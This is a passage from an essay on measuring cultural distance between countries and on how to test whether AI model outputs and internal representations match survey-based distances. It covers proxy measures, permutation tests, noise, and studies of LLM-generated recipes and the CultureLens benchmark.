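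The result also depends on the survey measure. *Culture, Diffusion, and Economic Development* (Harutyunyan and Özak, 2016) reports a correlation of −0.06 between genetic distance and distance on the Inglehart-Welzel map for 84 countries. On the map's two separate scales, genetic distance correlates at 0.17 with differences in traditional versus secular values, and at −0.19 with differences in survival versus self-expression values. Among narrower traits, the highest correlation is 0.36, for differences in how much people value obedience.

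Some of this weakness comes from countries that are culturally far from most others. Sweden, for example, is at the self-expression end of its scale, so it is far from many countries whose people are genetically close to Swedes. Harutyunyan and Özak used country fixed effects to adjust for how far each country tends to be from all the others. Their coefficients give the change in cultural distance, in standard deviations, that goes with an increase of one standard deviation in genetic distance. With the adjustment, the coefficient rose from −0.19 to 0.12 for survival and self-expression, and from 0.17 to 0.48 for Hofstede's individualism.

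Linguistic distance agrees with surveys much better in Harutyunyan and Özak's analysis than in the table. They put genetic, linguistic and religious distance into one model, with country effects and detailed geographic controls. Linguistic distance was clearly related to five of Hofstede's six dimensions, with coefficients from 0.16 to 0.35, while genetic distance was clearly related only to individualism. None of the three was clearly related to overall distance on the Inglehart-Welzel map. An evaluator who uses linguistic distance as a proxy for cultural distance can therefore expect it to reflect differences in some values but not others.

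### Does genetic distance measure culture or geography?

The economists Paola Giuliano, Antonio Spilimbergo and Giovanni Tonon argue that genetic distance reflects geography, not culture. Mountains and seas kept populations apart in the past, so they became genetically different. The same barriers make it expensive to move goods today. Genetic distance can therefore predict trade even if cultural differences have no effect on trade. As Harutyunyan and Özak recount, Giuliano and colleagues found that the link between genetic distance and trade in Europe disappeared once they controlled for geography.

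If genetic distance correlates with cultural distance only because both follow geography, then the time since two populations separated explains little of the cultural distance between them, and inheritance is a weaker reason to use language and religion as proxies.

Survey answers are a more direct test of this than trade, because transport costs do not affect them. Spolaore and Wacziarg report that in 2011 Klaus Desmet and colleagues compared European populations' answers to 430 WVS questions about life, family, religion and morals. Populations that were genetically closer gave more similar answers, even after the researchers allowed for geographic and linguistic distance. Spolaore and Wacziarg found a similar pattern in their own worldwide data, where adding geographic controls reduced the coefficient for genetic distance only from 0.27 to 0.26.

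However, their controls leave out climate and mountains, and mountains are central to the objection. Harutyunyan and Özak controlled for rugged terrain, climate, elevation and farming conditions, among other things. Most of the links between genetic distance and particular values then became too weak to distinguish from zero, but the links with individualism, trust, obedience, hard work and family ties remained. Geography therefore probably accounts for a good part of what genetic distance reflects, as Giuliano and colleagues argue, but it doesn't seem to account for all of it.

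Even if ancestry matters, it leaves most differences between individuals unexplained. In *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity* (2017), Desmet, Ignacio Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg used survey data from 76 countries to compare ethnic groups within each country. Ethnic identity helped predict people's values, but values varied far more within groups than between them.

### People of the same religion

The table does not include a correlation between religious distance and CFST. In *Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries*, White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan (2021) tested religion more directly by calculating CFST between religious groups, using WVS answers from 243,118 people in 88 countries. People with the same religion and a similar level of commitment to it gave more similar answers than people who differed in both, whether or not they lived in the same country.

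The similarity remained when White and colleagues left out openly religious values, so it does not only reflect questions about God and worship. It also remained when they allowed for geographic and linguistic distance between groups, which is good evidence that religion adds information to the other two proxies. Distances between denominations also followed their historical descent, which supports using a religious tree instead of an overlap index.

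The trees place non-religious people at the maximum distance from believers, which is too far, at least for Christians. *Religion binds people culturally across geographic borders*, LSE's summary of the research, reports that Christians, Jews and Buddhists were quite similar to non-religious people on many dimensions, while Hindus, Druze and people who worship their ancestors were far from them.

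Religion is still a weaker guide to values than nationality. White and colleagues found this in their data, and *Nations Versus Religions* (2014) found that nationality had a much stronger influence than religion across 121 religious groups in 56 countries. The study used 16 questions about personal values and the values people want children to learn. This suggests that a Christian in Nigeria will usually have more in common with a Nigerian Muslim than with a Christian in Sweden, at least on these questions.

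Countries may also differ more in how much religion matters to people than in which religion they follow. *Religion and global cultural diversity* applied CFST to the WVS and the European Values Study, a similar survey. The emphasis people place on religion differed between countries 5 to 10 times as much as the emphasis on family, politics or work. Measures of religious distance use affiliation, so they largely miss this difference in emphasis.

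Harutyunyan and Özak's results fit this explanation. With their full set of controls, religious distance was clearly related to differences in attitudes to hard work (coefficient 0.24), survival and self-expression values (0.20) and tolerance (0.14). The coefficient for traditional and secular values was only 0.04, even though religion weighs heavily in that scale. A devoutly Catholic country and a devoutly Muslim one can both be at the traditional end.

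### Where the proxies go wrong

Geographic distance wrongly ranks Mexico as culturally closer to the United States than Australia is. Mexico City is about 3,000 km from Washington and Canberra about 16,000 km, but Mexico's CFST from the United States is 0.077 and Australia's is 0.035. Linguistic distance ranks the two countries correctly, because most Australians and Americans speak English.

Singapore's small survey distance from the United States is harder to explain. It is 0.038, less than Britain's 0.046. Measures of geographic, genetic and religious distance would all put Singapore far from the United States, because it is on the other side of the world, most Singaporeans have Chinese ancestry, and Buddhists are the largest religious group. A measure of official or spoken language would put the two countries closer together, because Singapore uses English in government and schools.

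The published cultural distances partly support Muthukrishna and colleagues' view that Hong Kong, though genetically close to China, is culturally similar to both China and Britain. Hong Kong is 0.085 from China and 0.090 from the United States. The published figures don't include a distance between Hong Kong and Britain, so the American figure is only a rough substitute. Only Vietnam (0.057) and South Korea (0.073) are closer to China than Hong Kong is, which neither ancestry nor language would predict.

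Similarly, Taiwan's main language is Mandarin, as in China, yet its distance from China is 0.092. Vietnam is close to China in the survey, although Vietnamese and Chinese belong to different language families. Both countries are one-party communist states, and the WVS asks many questions about politics, so their closeness may owe more to recent history than to old connections.

Countries that share a border can also be culturally far apart. Pakistan borders China, but its cultural distance from China is 0.240, and only Qatar, Andorra and Yemen are more distant. India, which also borders China, is much closer at 0.106. Religiosity may explain part of the difference. Most people in China say religion matters little to them, and several of the countries culturally furthest from China are very religious, including the mainly Catholic Philippines (0.229).

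### Weak proxies or a partial survey?

The correlations may be low because geography, language and religion are poor guides to how people live, or because the WVS barely covers the parts of culture they predict reasonably well, such as food, music and weddings. Errors in survey answers would also lower the correlations, even if a proxy followed people's real values closely.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how much survey error could matter. The Facebook distances of Obradovich and colleagues correlate at 0.54 with WVS distances. Suppose both are equally good but imperfect measures of the same cultural distance, and their errors are unrelated. Each then correlates with the true distance at √0.54, or about 0.73. Dividing Spolaore and Wacziarg's 0.27 by 0.73 gives an estimate of the correlation between genetic distance and true cultural distance:

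0.27 / 0.73 = 0.37

Genetic distance would then account for about 14 per cent of the variance instead of 7. Facebook and the WVS cover different subjects, so the assumptions do not hold exactly. But survey error would have to be much larger than this to hide a strong relation.

The Facebook data also help to test whether the survey's choice of subjects explains its weak agreement with the proxies. They seem to cover a wider range of subjects, since Obradovich and colleagues needed 29 composite scales to account for 80 per cent of the variation between countries in the Facebook data, compared with 11 for the survey answers. If the proxies reflected parts of culture that the survey leaves out, they should agree better with this broader measure. Yet across 69 countries, geographic, linguistic, religious and genetic distance all had only small positive correlations with it. Obradovich and colleagues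 also reported only the four best-performing versions of each proxy, so a typical version would do worse.

This is evidence that the proxies are weak, but it isn't conclusive, because Facebook interests are also an incomplete record of customs. A person's clicks may show that she likes weddings without showing what happens at them. A proxy could still be a good guide to one custom even if it reflects culture as a whole poorly.

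The Facebook data also suggest why the proxies are weak. Obradovich and colleagues compared regions within Europe and found that every region except Flanders in Belgium and Donegal in Ireland was most similar to another region of its own country. Both exceptions lie along borders less than 200 years old. Catalonia, by contrast, borders France but was more similar to every other Spanish region than to France as a whole. People in one country share schools, laws and news media, and none of the proxies measures these directly. An AI model could therefore describe every country accurately even if the differences between its descriptions correlated only weakly with geographic distance.

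## Testing whether AI outputs match a set of distances

To test whether AI outputs differ between countries in the same pattern as a set of benchmark distances, an evaluator builds a distance matrix from the outputs and correlates it with the benchmark matrix. The calculation is simple, and most of the work goes into ruling out other reasons for a match.

### From prompts to a distance matrix

The evaluator gives the model the same prompts for every country in the benchmark, changing only the country's name. Adding prompts that name no country is useful for recording the model's default answers.

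Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on ten WVS questions for 40 countries. They asked each model for the probability of every possible answer, repeated each query ten times and averaged the results. They chose this over asking for a single answer many times and counting the replies, because variation between a model's replies does not necessarily match variation between people.

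The evaluator can put these answer shares into a formula for survey distance, such as CFST. When the model and the survey share the same questions and formula, any mismatch comes from the answers rather than the scoring.

Free text needs an extra step. A language model converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The usual distance between two embeddings u and v is the cosine distance:

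d = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching numbers in u and v, and |u| is the length of u. The distance is 0 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

Descriptions of 40 weddings have a lot in common, so their embeddings all point in roughly the same direction. Arif and colleagues faced this problem with models' internal states and subtracted the average over all countries before measuring distances. This can change the distances greatly. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, and two countries were at (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine distance is 0.02. If the average over all countries is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the distance becomes 2.

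Place names can distort the distances too. Texts about Norway and Sweden may get similar embeddings partly because the two names often occur together. Replacing the names of countries, cities and peoples with neutral placeholders reduces this problem.

Some evaluators vary the language of the prompt instead of the country. If one Spanish prompt represents ten countries, those countries have identical outputs and amount to a single observation. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by giving countries that share a language the same responses each time it resamples the data. It also repeats the analysis without countries that use English, French or Spanish.

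Once both matrices list the same countries in the same order, the evaluator uses each pair of countries once to calculate Pearson's r and a rank correlation. Neither depends on the overall size of the distances, so the evaluator should check it separately. Daryani and colleagues did this by dividing the spread of a model's country positions by the spread of the survey positions. On the traditional versus secular-rational scale, the ratio for Claude was 0.65, so Claude placed countries closer together than they are in the survey.

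### Why pairs are not independent

Arif and colleagues compared 43 countries, which make 903 pairs. Each country is in 42 of them, so if a model writes something odd about Japan, 42 distances change at once. A standard significance test greatly overstates the evidence because it treats the 903 pairs as independent. For a correlation of only 0.10, it gives a p-value of about 0.003, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about three times in a thousand.

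*The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) gives a real example with 17 languages. To strengthen a model's preference for grammatical sentences, the experiment altered the model's internal state as it read one language, using a pattern taken from another. The benefit seemed smaller when the two languages were less alike. Treating all 272 ordered pairs as independent gave p = 0.0006, but treating the 17 languages as the units gave p = 0.155, which is no real evidence of a trend.

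### The permutation test

The usual remedy is a permutation test that Nathan Mantel published in 1967 for detecting clusters of disease. For country distances it works like this:

1. Calculate the correlation between the AI matrix and the benchmark.
2. Shuffle the country labels of one matrix, moving each country's row and column together. France might get Peru's distances, and Peru might get Kenya's.
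3. Calculate the correlation again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Count the shuffles that gave a correlation at least as high as the real one. Add 1 to this count and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. The result is the p-value.

With 2,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2,001, or 0.0005. Very small samples cannot give a convincing result. Four countries can be ordered in only 24 ways, so even a perfect match would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time.

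Shuffling whole countries keeps the structure of the matrix, so a country that is far from all the others is still far from them under its new label. Shuffling the 903 distances individually would destroy this structure and bring back the original error.

### Resampling countries and adding country terms

To estimate how precise the correlation is, which a p-value does not show, the evaluator can draw 43 countries at random from the original 43, allowing repeats, and recalculate the correlation. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95 per cent of the results form a confidence interval. When a country appears twice in a draw, the evaluator should leave out its distance to itself, because a zero in both matrices inflates the correlation.

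The interval and the permutation test can disagree. In one of Rahbar's analyses, the correlation across 13 languages was −0.47. The permutation test gave p = 0.025, but the interval, from −0.77 to 0.18, included zero. The analysis gave some evidence of a relation among those languages, but the strength of the relation depended heavily on which languages were in the sample.

A regression can include a term for each country. *Where meanings converge and diverge* uses a model of this kind for 3,240 pairs of languages. In simplified form, it is

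d<sub>ij</sub> = α + β₁G<sub>ij</sub> + β₂L<sub>ij</sub> + ½(u<sub>i</sub> + u<sub>j</sub>) + error

Here d<sub>ij</sub> is the measured difference between i and j, G<sub>ij</sub> is their geographic distance and L<sub>ij</sub> is their linguistic distance. The term u<sub>i</sub> is high if i is far from most others. If i and j were countries instead of languages, u<sub>i</sub> would prevent one unusual country from creating an apparent trend. Because G and L are in the same regression, β₁ estimates the effect of geography among pairs with equal linguistic distance.

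### When neighbours resemble each other

Another problem is that nearby countries are alike in many ways, and neither a permutation test nor country terms fully solve it. *Neighbours and relatives*, a paper on cultural evolution (not the language study with almost the same title), notes that countries with more Nobel prizes also have more IKEA stores. Both are concentrated in northern Europe, and neither causes the other.

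Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, measured how often treating nations as independent misleads researchers. They simulated 236 nations with two unrelated variables. An ordinary regression should show a relation between the variables in about 5 per cent of simulations. It showed one in up to 77 per cent when both variables were strongly clustered on the map, and the figure was 36 per cent when the clustering followed shared cultural ancestry.

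Common controls still left many false positives. Comparing countries only within continents gave a false positive rate of 35 per cent under strong geographic clustering, and controlling for latitude left the rate above 50 per cent. Claessens and colleagues found that models in which nearby countries have similar unexplained differences worked better. These reduced the rate to 23 per cent and could still detect moderate real relations. A similar adjustment for related languages eliminated the false positives due to shared ancestry. When they applied these methods to 12 published correlations, half became compatible with zero.

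Such adjustments do not require a complete language tree. *Parasites and politics* argues that any information about how cultures are related is better than assuming they are all equally related.

The simulations used one score per country, but distance matrices have the same problem. In *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, Guillot and Rousset (2011) showed that the partial Mantel test, which many evaluators would use to correct for it, does not work when both variables are clustered. This test uses regression to remove geographic distance from both matrices and then shuffles the labels. With the strongest clustering they tried, tests that should have given 5 per cent false positives gave 25 to 40 per cent with 50 locations, and up to 55 per cent with 200.

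The shuffling causes the problem. Regression removes only part of the geographic pattern, so neighbouring places still have similar residuals. Shuffling breaks up these clusters, so the shuffled correlations vary less than correlations between two unrelated but clustered variables would. As a result, an ordinary chance correlation looks unusually strong.

According to Guillot and Rousset, the simple Mantel test is a valid test of whether one variable is related to location, provided the variable has no overall trend across the map. People's values and AI descriptions are both likely to be clustered geographically, so an evaluator can trust a p-value for AI distances against kilometres more than one for AI distances against survey distances.

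Arif and colleagues removed the effects of geographic distance, world region and subregion from their model distances and survey distances. The correlations between the two fell by 0.05 to 0.09 but remained positive. The size of the remaining correlations is informative, but the p-values may be too small because the researchers tested significance by shuffling labels.

### Noise from the prompt

Small changes in a prompt can change a model's answers. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave 180 survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o. They reversed the order of the options or asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data.

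The answers a model can choose from can determine whether there are any distances to analyse. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in one country and in another. When GPT-4o was allowed to say it had no preference, it always did, so all 11 countries scored the same. Without that option, it ranked some countries above others.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested 12 models with 30 wordings of the instructions. In 42 per cent of the combinations of model and question, answers varied more with wording and random sampling than between models. A friendlier or more combative tone moved one model by 2.4 units on the Inglehart-Welzel map, a distance comparable to that between countries.

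These results do not show directly how noisy a distance matrix would be. Nguyen and Ahmad compared the noise with differences between models, but a test of cultural distance must compare it with differences between countries. Khan and colleagues measured the models' own answers when they tested answer formats. A change in wording disturbs the distances only if its effect differs from country to country. If it raised the share of yes answers by five points for every country, the gaps between countries would not change.

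Asking for answer shares may reduce the noise. Daryani and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Liu and others in which shares from the original and reworded prompts correlated above 0.96. But the correlation could be high simply because some answers are popular everywhere. Distances depend on the much smaller differences between countries, which could still be noisy.

The evaluator can measure the noise by repeating each prompt. If two sets of texts about Kenya from the same prompts are 0.10 apart, and texts about two different countries are 0.12 apart on average, noise accounts for most of the measured distance.

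### Noise from the embedding

The choice of embedding model also affects the results. In *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion*, Chen (2026) compared how 20 language editions of Wikipedia describe the same concepts. With one embedding model, articles on religion differed between languages by 0.034 more than articles on neutral subjects such as numbers and animals. With two others, the gap was only 0.010 and 0.004, neither statistically significant.

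The order of the results was more stable. Religion ranked first and science and technology last with all three embedding models, and the other two models' rankings of individual concepts correlated with the first model's at 0.75 and 0.79. An evaluator should therefore use at least two embedding models and trust the order of distances more than their size.

Comparing texts in different languages causes a more serious problem. Chen found that even for neutral articles, the embedding distance was 0.107 between Persian and Indonesian but 0.389 between Hindi and Chinese. Distances were smaller within language families than between them. Raw embedding distances could therefore match a linguistic benchmark even if the texts had no cultural differences.

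Chen addresses this by subtracting the average distance between neutral articles in the same pair of languages. Suppose descriptions of weddings are 0.42 apart between Hindi and Chinese, and 0.20 apart between Persian and Indonesian. Subtracting gives 0.031 and 0.093, so the Persian and Indonesian descriptions are now further apart than the Hindi and Chinese ones. Asking the model for every description in English avoids most of this problem, but it might answer differently in the local language.

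Measurement can also get worse as distance grows. Rahbar trained a simple classifier on a model's internal states to recognise grammatical errors in one language, then applied it to others. It worked less well on more distant languages (r = −0.66). But even when the classifier was trained and tested on the same language, it did no better than chance in Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, which were four of the five most distant languages. Without these four, the correlation was −0.47, though the narrower range of distances may explain part of the change.

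An evaluator could try every combination of prompt, embedding model and distance formula and report the best match. It is better to choose in advance, as Arif and colleagues did when they fixed which layer of each model to study. For Llama, that layer correlated with survey distances at 0.34, while choosing the best layer afterwards would have given 0.51.

### How noise lowers a correlation

Random noise makes a correlation weaker than the true relation. The attenuation formula gives the size of the effect:

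observed r = true r × √(reliability of AI distances × reliability of benchmark)

Reliability is the share of the variance in a measure that is not random noise. The evaluator can estimate it for the AI distances by building the matrix twice with different wordings and correlating the two versions.

Suppose the true correlation is 0.60, the AI distances have a reliability of 0.5 and the benchmark has a reliability of 0.9. The observed correlation will be about 0.60 × √0.45 = 0.40. Even with a true correlation of 1, the observed correlation would be only about 0.67.

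Averaging several runs increases reliability. If one run has a reliability of 0.5, the average of four has a reliability of (4 × 0.5)/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.8, and the expected correlation rises from 0.40 to 0.51. But neither averaging nor the formula corrects errors that recur in every run, such as a repeated stereotype about Nigeria, so a model's outputs can be perfectly reliable and still be wrong.

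### What a match with a proxy implies

Suppose a geographic benchmark correlates with survey distances at 0.29, the highest figure that Muthukrishna and colleagues found, and AI distances correlate with the benchmark at 0.30. The AI distances could still show no agreement with the survey distances.

If a is the correlation between proxy and survey, and b is the correlation between AI and proxy, then the correlation between AI and survey must lie between

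ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

The limits follow from the fact that the partial correlation between AI and survey, after removing the proxy from both, must lie between −1 and 1. With these numbers:

- ab = 0.29 × 0.30 = 0.087
- √((1 − 0.0841)(1 − 0.09)) = √(0.9159 × 0.91) = 0.913
- lower limit: 0.087 − 0.913 = −0.83
- upper limit: 0.087 + 0.913 = 1.00

The correlation between the AI's distances and the survey's could therefore be anywhere from −0.83 to almost 1. A value of −0.83 is unlikely, because the model would have to make countries seem more alike the more their people disagreed. If the two sets of distances were related only through the proxy, their correlation would be 0.087.

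Stronger correlations narrow the range, but only if the proxy itself is good:

| Proxy with survey | AI with proxy | Possible range for AI with survey |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 0.30 | −0.83 to 1.00 |
| 0.29 | 0.60 | −0.59 to 0.94 |
| 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.01 to 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.28 to 1.00 |

An AI that reproduced the survey distances perfectly would score only 0.29 against this proxy, because that is the survey distances' own score against it. An AI that reproduced the map distances perfectly would score 1.00 against the proxy, but still only 0.29 against the survey. A score above 0.29 against the proxy therefore doesn't indicate greater accuracy, and a developer who trained a model to raise it further would make the model worse at matching the survey.

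The calculation is valid only if all three correlations are of the same type and cover the same country pairs. The figure of 0.29 is imprecise, and it covers only distances from the United States, so the evaluator should not combine it with an AI correlation over all pairs. Where survey data exist, the evaluator can avoid these complications by comparing the AI distances with the survey directly.

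### The shortcut problem

A model can match a geographic benchmark by only grouping countries into regions. Suppose an evaluator tests 40 countries, eight in each of five regions. Countries in the same region are 2,000 km apart on average, with a standard deviation of 1,000 km, and countries in different regions are 9,000 km apart on average, with a standard deviation of 4,000 km. The model writes one description per region and changes only the country's name, so the distance between two descriptions is 0 within a region and, say, 1 between regions. These distances have a correlation of 0.59 with geographic distance. The permutation test would give a very small p-value, even though the model describes Thailand the same way as Indonesia, and Sweden the same way as Italy.

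To check whether the AI distances reflect only regions, the evaluator can build a matrix with 0 for two countries in the same region and 1 for any other pair, and correlate it with the benchmark. The AI distances should correlate with the benchmark more strongly than this matrix does. In Arif and colleagues' data, such a matrix correlated with survey distances at 0.28, and kilometres alone at 0.25. Distances from Gemma, one of the three models they studied, also correlated at 0.28. The correlation was still 0.23 after they removed geography, so Gemma's distances did not simply reflect regions.

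Rahbar recommends checking any score of this kind in a similar way, by destroying the real correspondence and seeing how much of the score remains. Training a language model to imitate brain scans of people reading sentences raised its similarity to the scans from 0.10 to 0.34. Training it on shuffled scans, which no longer matched the sentences, still gave 0.31.

A stricter version of the permutation test shuffles country labels only within regions, so that Sweden can swap with Italy but not with Thailand. A model that relies entirely on regions gets the same correlation after every shuffle, so its p-value is 1. A model that also correctly distinguishes countries within each region should lose some of its correlation when the labels move. This version also keeps the broad geographic clusters in place, which reduces the problem Guillot and Rousset identified.

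The evaluator can also test the model on cases that geography ranks wrongly. For example, Mexico is closer to the United States than Australia is, but culturally more distant. One such case is weak evidence, but several dozen, chosen before the test, would show whether the model's outputs match geographic distance or the survey results where the two disagree.

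## Do AI outputs differ more for countries that are further apart?

They do in some tests but not in others. When English-language cooks adapt a foreign dish, their recipes depart slightly more from the original if the two countries are further apart. Recipes from language models mostly don't follow this pattern. But the distances between countries in some models' internal representations do resemble those measured by surveys, even after researchers account for geography.

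### How people's recipes change with distance

Carichon and colleagues (2025) built GlobalFusion, a dataset for measuring how dishes change when people adapt them to another cuisine. It contains 500 dishes from 54 countries and about 105,000 variations on them. For couscous, it has 167 Moroccan recipes and 426 variations, such as Jamaican jerk couscous, from 35 countries.

The study reduces each recipe to its meaningful words and the share of the text that each one makes up. It then compares recipes using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which in its simplest form is

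D = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

Here p is a word's share in the original recipes, q is its share in the variation, and m is the average of p and q. The divergence is 0 if the two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 1 if they have no words in common. For example, if the original is half "lamb" and half "couscous", and the variation is half "chicken" and half "couscous", the divergence is 0.5.

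Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi derive five measures from this idea:

- Newness: the share of words that appear or disappear to an unusual degree. Appearances count four times as much as disappearances.
- Uniqueness: the divergence between the variation and all the original recipes combined.
- Difference: the share of original recipes that are further from the variation than original recipes usually are from each other.
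- New surprise: the share of word pairs, such as "jerk" near "chicken", that do not occur together in the originals.
- Divergent surprise: how much the company that shared words keep has changed, for example if "couscous" now appears near "pineapple" instead of "carrot".

They correlated each measure with four distances: straight-line distance on the Inglehart-Welzel map, kilometres between capitals, the distance between the countries' closest major languages, and the distance between their main religions.

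| | Inglehart-Welzel | Geographic | Linguistic | Religious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newness | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Uniqueness | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Difference | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| New surprise | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Divergent surprise | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Every measure except newness rises with every distance, but the correlations are weak. The strongest, 0.27, accounts for about 7.5 per cent of the variance. One reason is that each recipe counts separately, and two cooks from the same country may make couscous very differently. Averaging all the recipes for each country pair would probably give higher correlations.

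The reported p-values are not informative. There are so many recipes that even a correlation of −0.02 is statistically significant, but the recipes are not independent evidence about distance. All Jamaican versions of Moroccan dishes, for example, share the same distance. About 7 per cent of the variations come from the dish's own country, at a distance of zero. If the correlations include them, they partly reflect the expected similarity between recipes for the same dish from the same country, such as Moroccan recipes for couscous.

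A larger problem is that each recipe's country is taken from its title, and all the recipes come from English-language websites. One of the couscous variations is "Thai-inspired", which suggests the cook was not Thai. The dataset also has more recipes for Mexican lasagne (257) than for Italian lasagne (109), and Mexican lasagne is probably more familiar to American cooks than to Mexican ones. The study therefore partly measures how English-speaking cooks imagine other cuisines.

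### Why religious distance fitted best

Each of the four measures that rise with distance correlates most strongly with religious distance. When Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi put the measures into one regression, along with recipe length, variety of vocabulary and the share of new ingredients, it explained 14.5 per cent of the variance in religious distance, compared with 9.7 per cent for geographic distance, 6.0 per cent for linguistic distance and 5.4 per cent for distance on the Inglehart-Welzel map. The researchers do not explain why the relationship is strongest for religious distance.

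Food rules are the obvious explanation for the link between recipes and religious distance, but the study's analysis offers weak evidence against it. A cook who adapts a pork dish for a Muslim country has to replace the pork, and often the wine as well, so if food rules were the main reason, the link should depend heavily on changes of ingredient. New ingredients account for about 48 per cent of the link between new surprise and religious distance, but 75 per cent of the link between new surprise and geographic distance. The share is also higher for geographic distance with the other three measures. Ingredients therefore seem to matter even more for geographic distance, perhaps because different crops grow in different places.

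The choice of countries may matter more. The five countries with the most dishes are Mexico, Italy, Greece, the United States and France, all historically Christian. Religious distance from these countries mainly separates Europe and the Americas from Asia, North Africa and the Middle East, which is also a major division between cuisines. Mexico and Italy, for example, are close in religious distance but far apart geographically. A variable recording only whether two countries are both historically Christian might do as well as the full religious distance, in which case the result would be little evidence about religious practice.

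The poor result for the Inglehart-Welzel map is easier to understand, because the map summarises values, not habits. The map also did no better than chance at predicting similar tastes in food in Vieira and colleagues' Facebook data.

### When language models write the recipes

Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi (2026), in *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?*, gave the same dishes and countries to eight open models, including Llama 3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B. In a typical prompt, they asked for an authentic Jamaican version of Moroccan couscous. In other prompts, they replaced "authentic" with "creative", "surprising" or another keyword. They compared all of the models' usable recipes, about 1.3 million, with the human originals.

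The models' recipes did not vary with cultural distance as human recipes did. In human recipes, new surprise and difference had the strongest correlations with distance. The correlation for new surprise had the opposite sign in all eight models. For difference, it had the opposite sign in six models and was negligible in the two Gemma models. Uniqueness still rose with distance, but much less than in human recipes. Most models reproduced the human pattern for newness, but this matters little because newness is barely related to distance.

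Larger and newer models did not follow distance more closely. Llama 3 70B did no better than smaller models, and Gemma 3 was little or no better than Gemma 2.

Part of the failure may come from how the study measures change. The models' recipes were far from the human originals even when the prompt asked for the dish's own country, so they had little room to move further away. With the creative keywords, both Qwen models averaged above 0.99 on the difference measure, which has a maximum of 1, so their scores could hardly rise with distance. Gemma 2 scored lower, between 0.66 and 0.82, and its correlation did not change sign, which fits this explanation. But a ceiling would push correlations towards zero, so it cannot by itself explain why others turned negative.

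The researchers applied a fairly strong repetition penalty, which discourages a model from reusing words. But a good recipe has to mention its ingredients again in the instructions. The penalty could be one reason all the models had trouble using the ingredients they had listed, and one reason for their unusual vocabulary.

A fairer test would compare a model's recipe for Jamaican couscous with its recipe for Moroccan couscous. Both would have the model's usual style, so any remaining differences would more likely come from the change of country. Carichon and colleagues acknowledge that measuring everything against human recipes is a limitation.

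Other results are harder to attribute to style. Models put the wrong country in a recipe's title in 15 to 40 per cent of cases, even when the prompt named the right one. Most mistakes stayed within a region, with China replacing Taiwan or Japan, and Morocco replacing Tunisia. Such errors remove differences between neighbours but keep those between continents, so a model could make many of them and still match a geographic benchmark by distinguishing only between regions.

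The models also replaced more of the original dish than people did, using ingredients typical of the new country. People tended to keep the main ingredients and change something else, so a Jamaican couscous still resembled Moroccan cooking. The six models that followed instructions well kept 67 to 72 per cent of the usual ingredients in Middle Eastern dishes, compared with 83 to 87 per cent in Caribbean ones.

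This suggests that the models did respond to the country in the prompt, but in a way that the study's main comparison cannot detect, because it measures each variation against the original dish rather than against variations from other countries. The Jamaican and Thai versions of couscous might differ from each other by about as much as the two cuisines do, even if neither version's distance from the Moroccan original fits the benchmark.

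### Distances between countries inside a model

In October 2026, Arif and colleagues compared countries inside three models instead of comparing the text they produce. Their benchmark, CultureLens, has 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands over a wrapped birthday present, and the model has to advise the host what to do with it. (The documented custom is to open it later.)

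The researchers recorded the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, just before it began to answer. They averaged these states over all the situations for each country (a mean of about 120 per country) and calculated the cosine distance between the averages for each pair of countries. They used rank correlations to compare these distances with distances based on 33 World Values Survey questions and the two Inglehart-Welzel scales, across the 43 countries with survey data.

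| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with survey distances | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| After removing geography | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Highest correlation at any layer | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Same layer, after removing geography | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The first two rows use one layer per model, which the researchers chose in advance. A layer is one of the successive steps in which a model processes text. A correlation remains after removing the effect of geography, so among pairs of countries about equally far apart on the map, those with similar survey answers tend to be closer inside the model.

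Removing geography lowered the correlations by a similar amount at every layer, usually between 0.06 and 0.10, so the result does not depend on which layer is used. Qwen's apparent advantage comes at least partly from the choice of layer, since the three models are almost equal at their best layers.

Shared languages and religions could still explain some of the remaining agreement. Argentina and Spain are far apart, but texts about them have much in common because both countries are Spanish-speaking and historically Catholic. Repeating the analysis while controlling for linguistic and religious distance as well would show how much of the agreement they explain.

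The models agree with each other more than with the survey. Over all 2,775 pairs of the 75 countries, Llama's distances correlate at 0.86 with Qwen's, and Gemma's correlate at 0.70 with each of the others. Random noise would have lowered these figures too, so it cannot be the main reason for the weaker agreement with the survey. The three models come from different companies but probably learned a similar picture of the world from similar texts. Averaging their distances would not correct errors they share.

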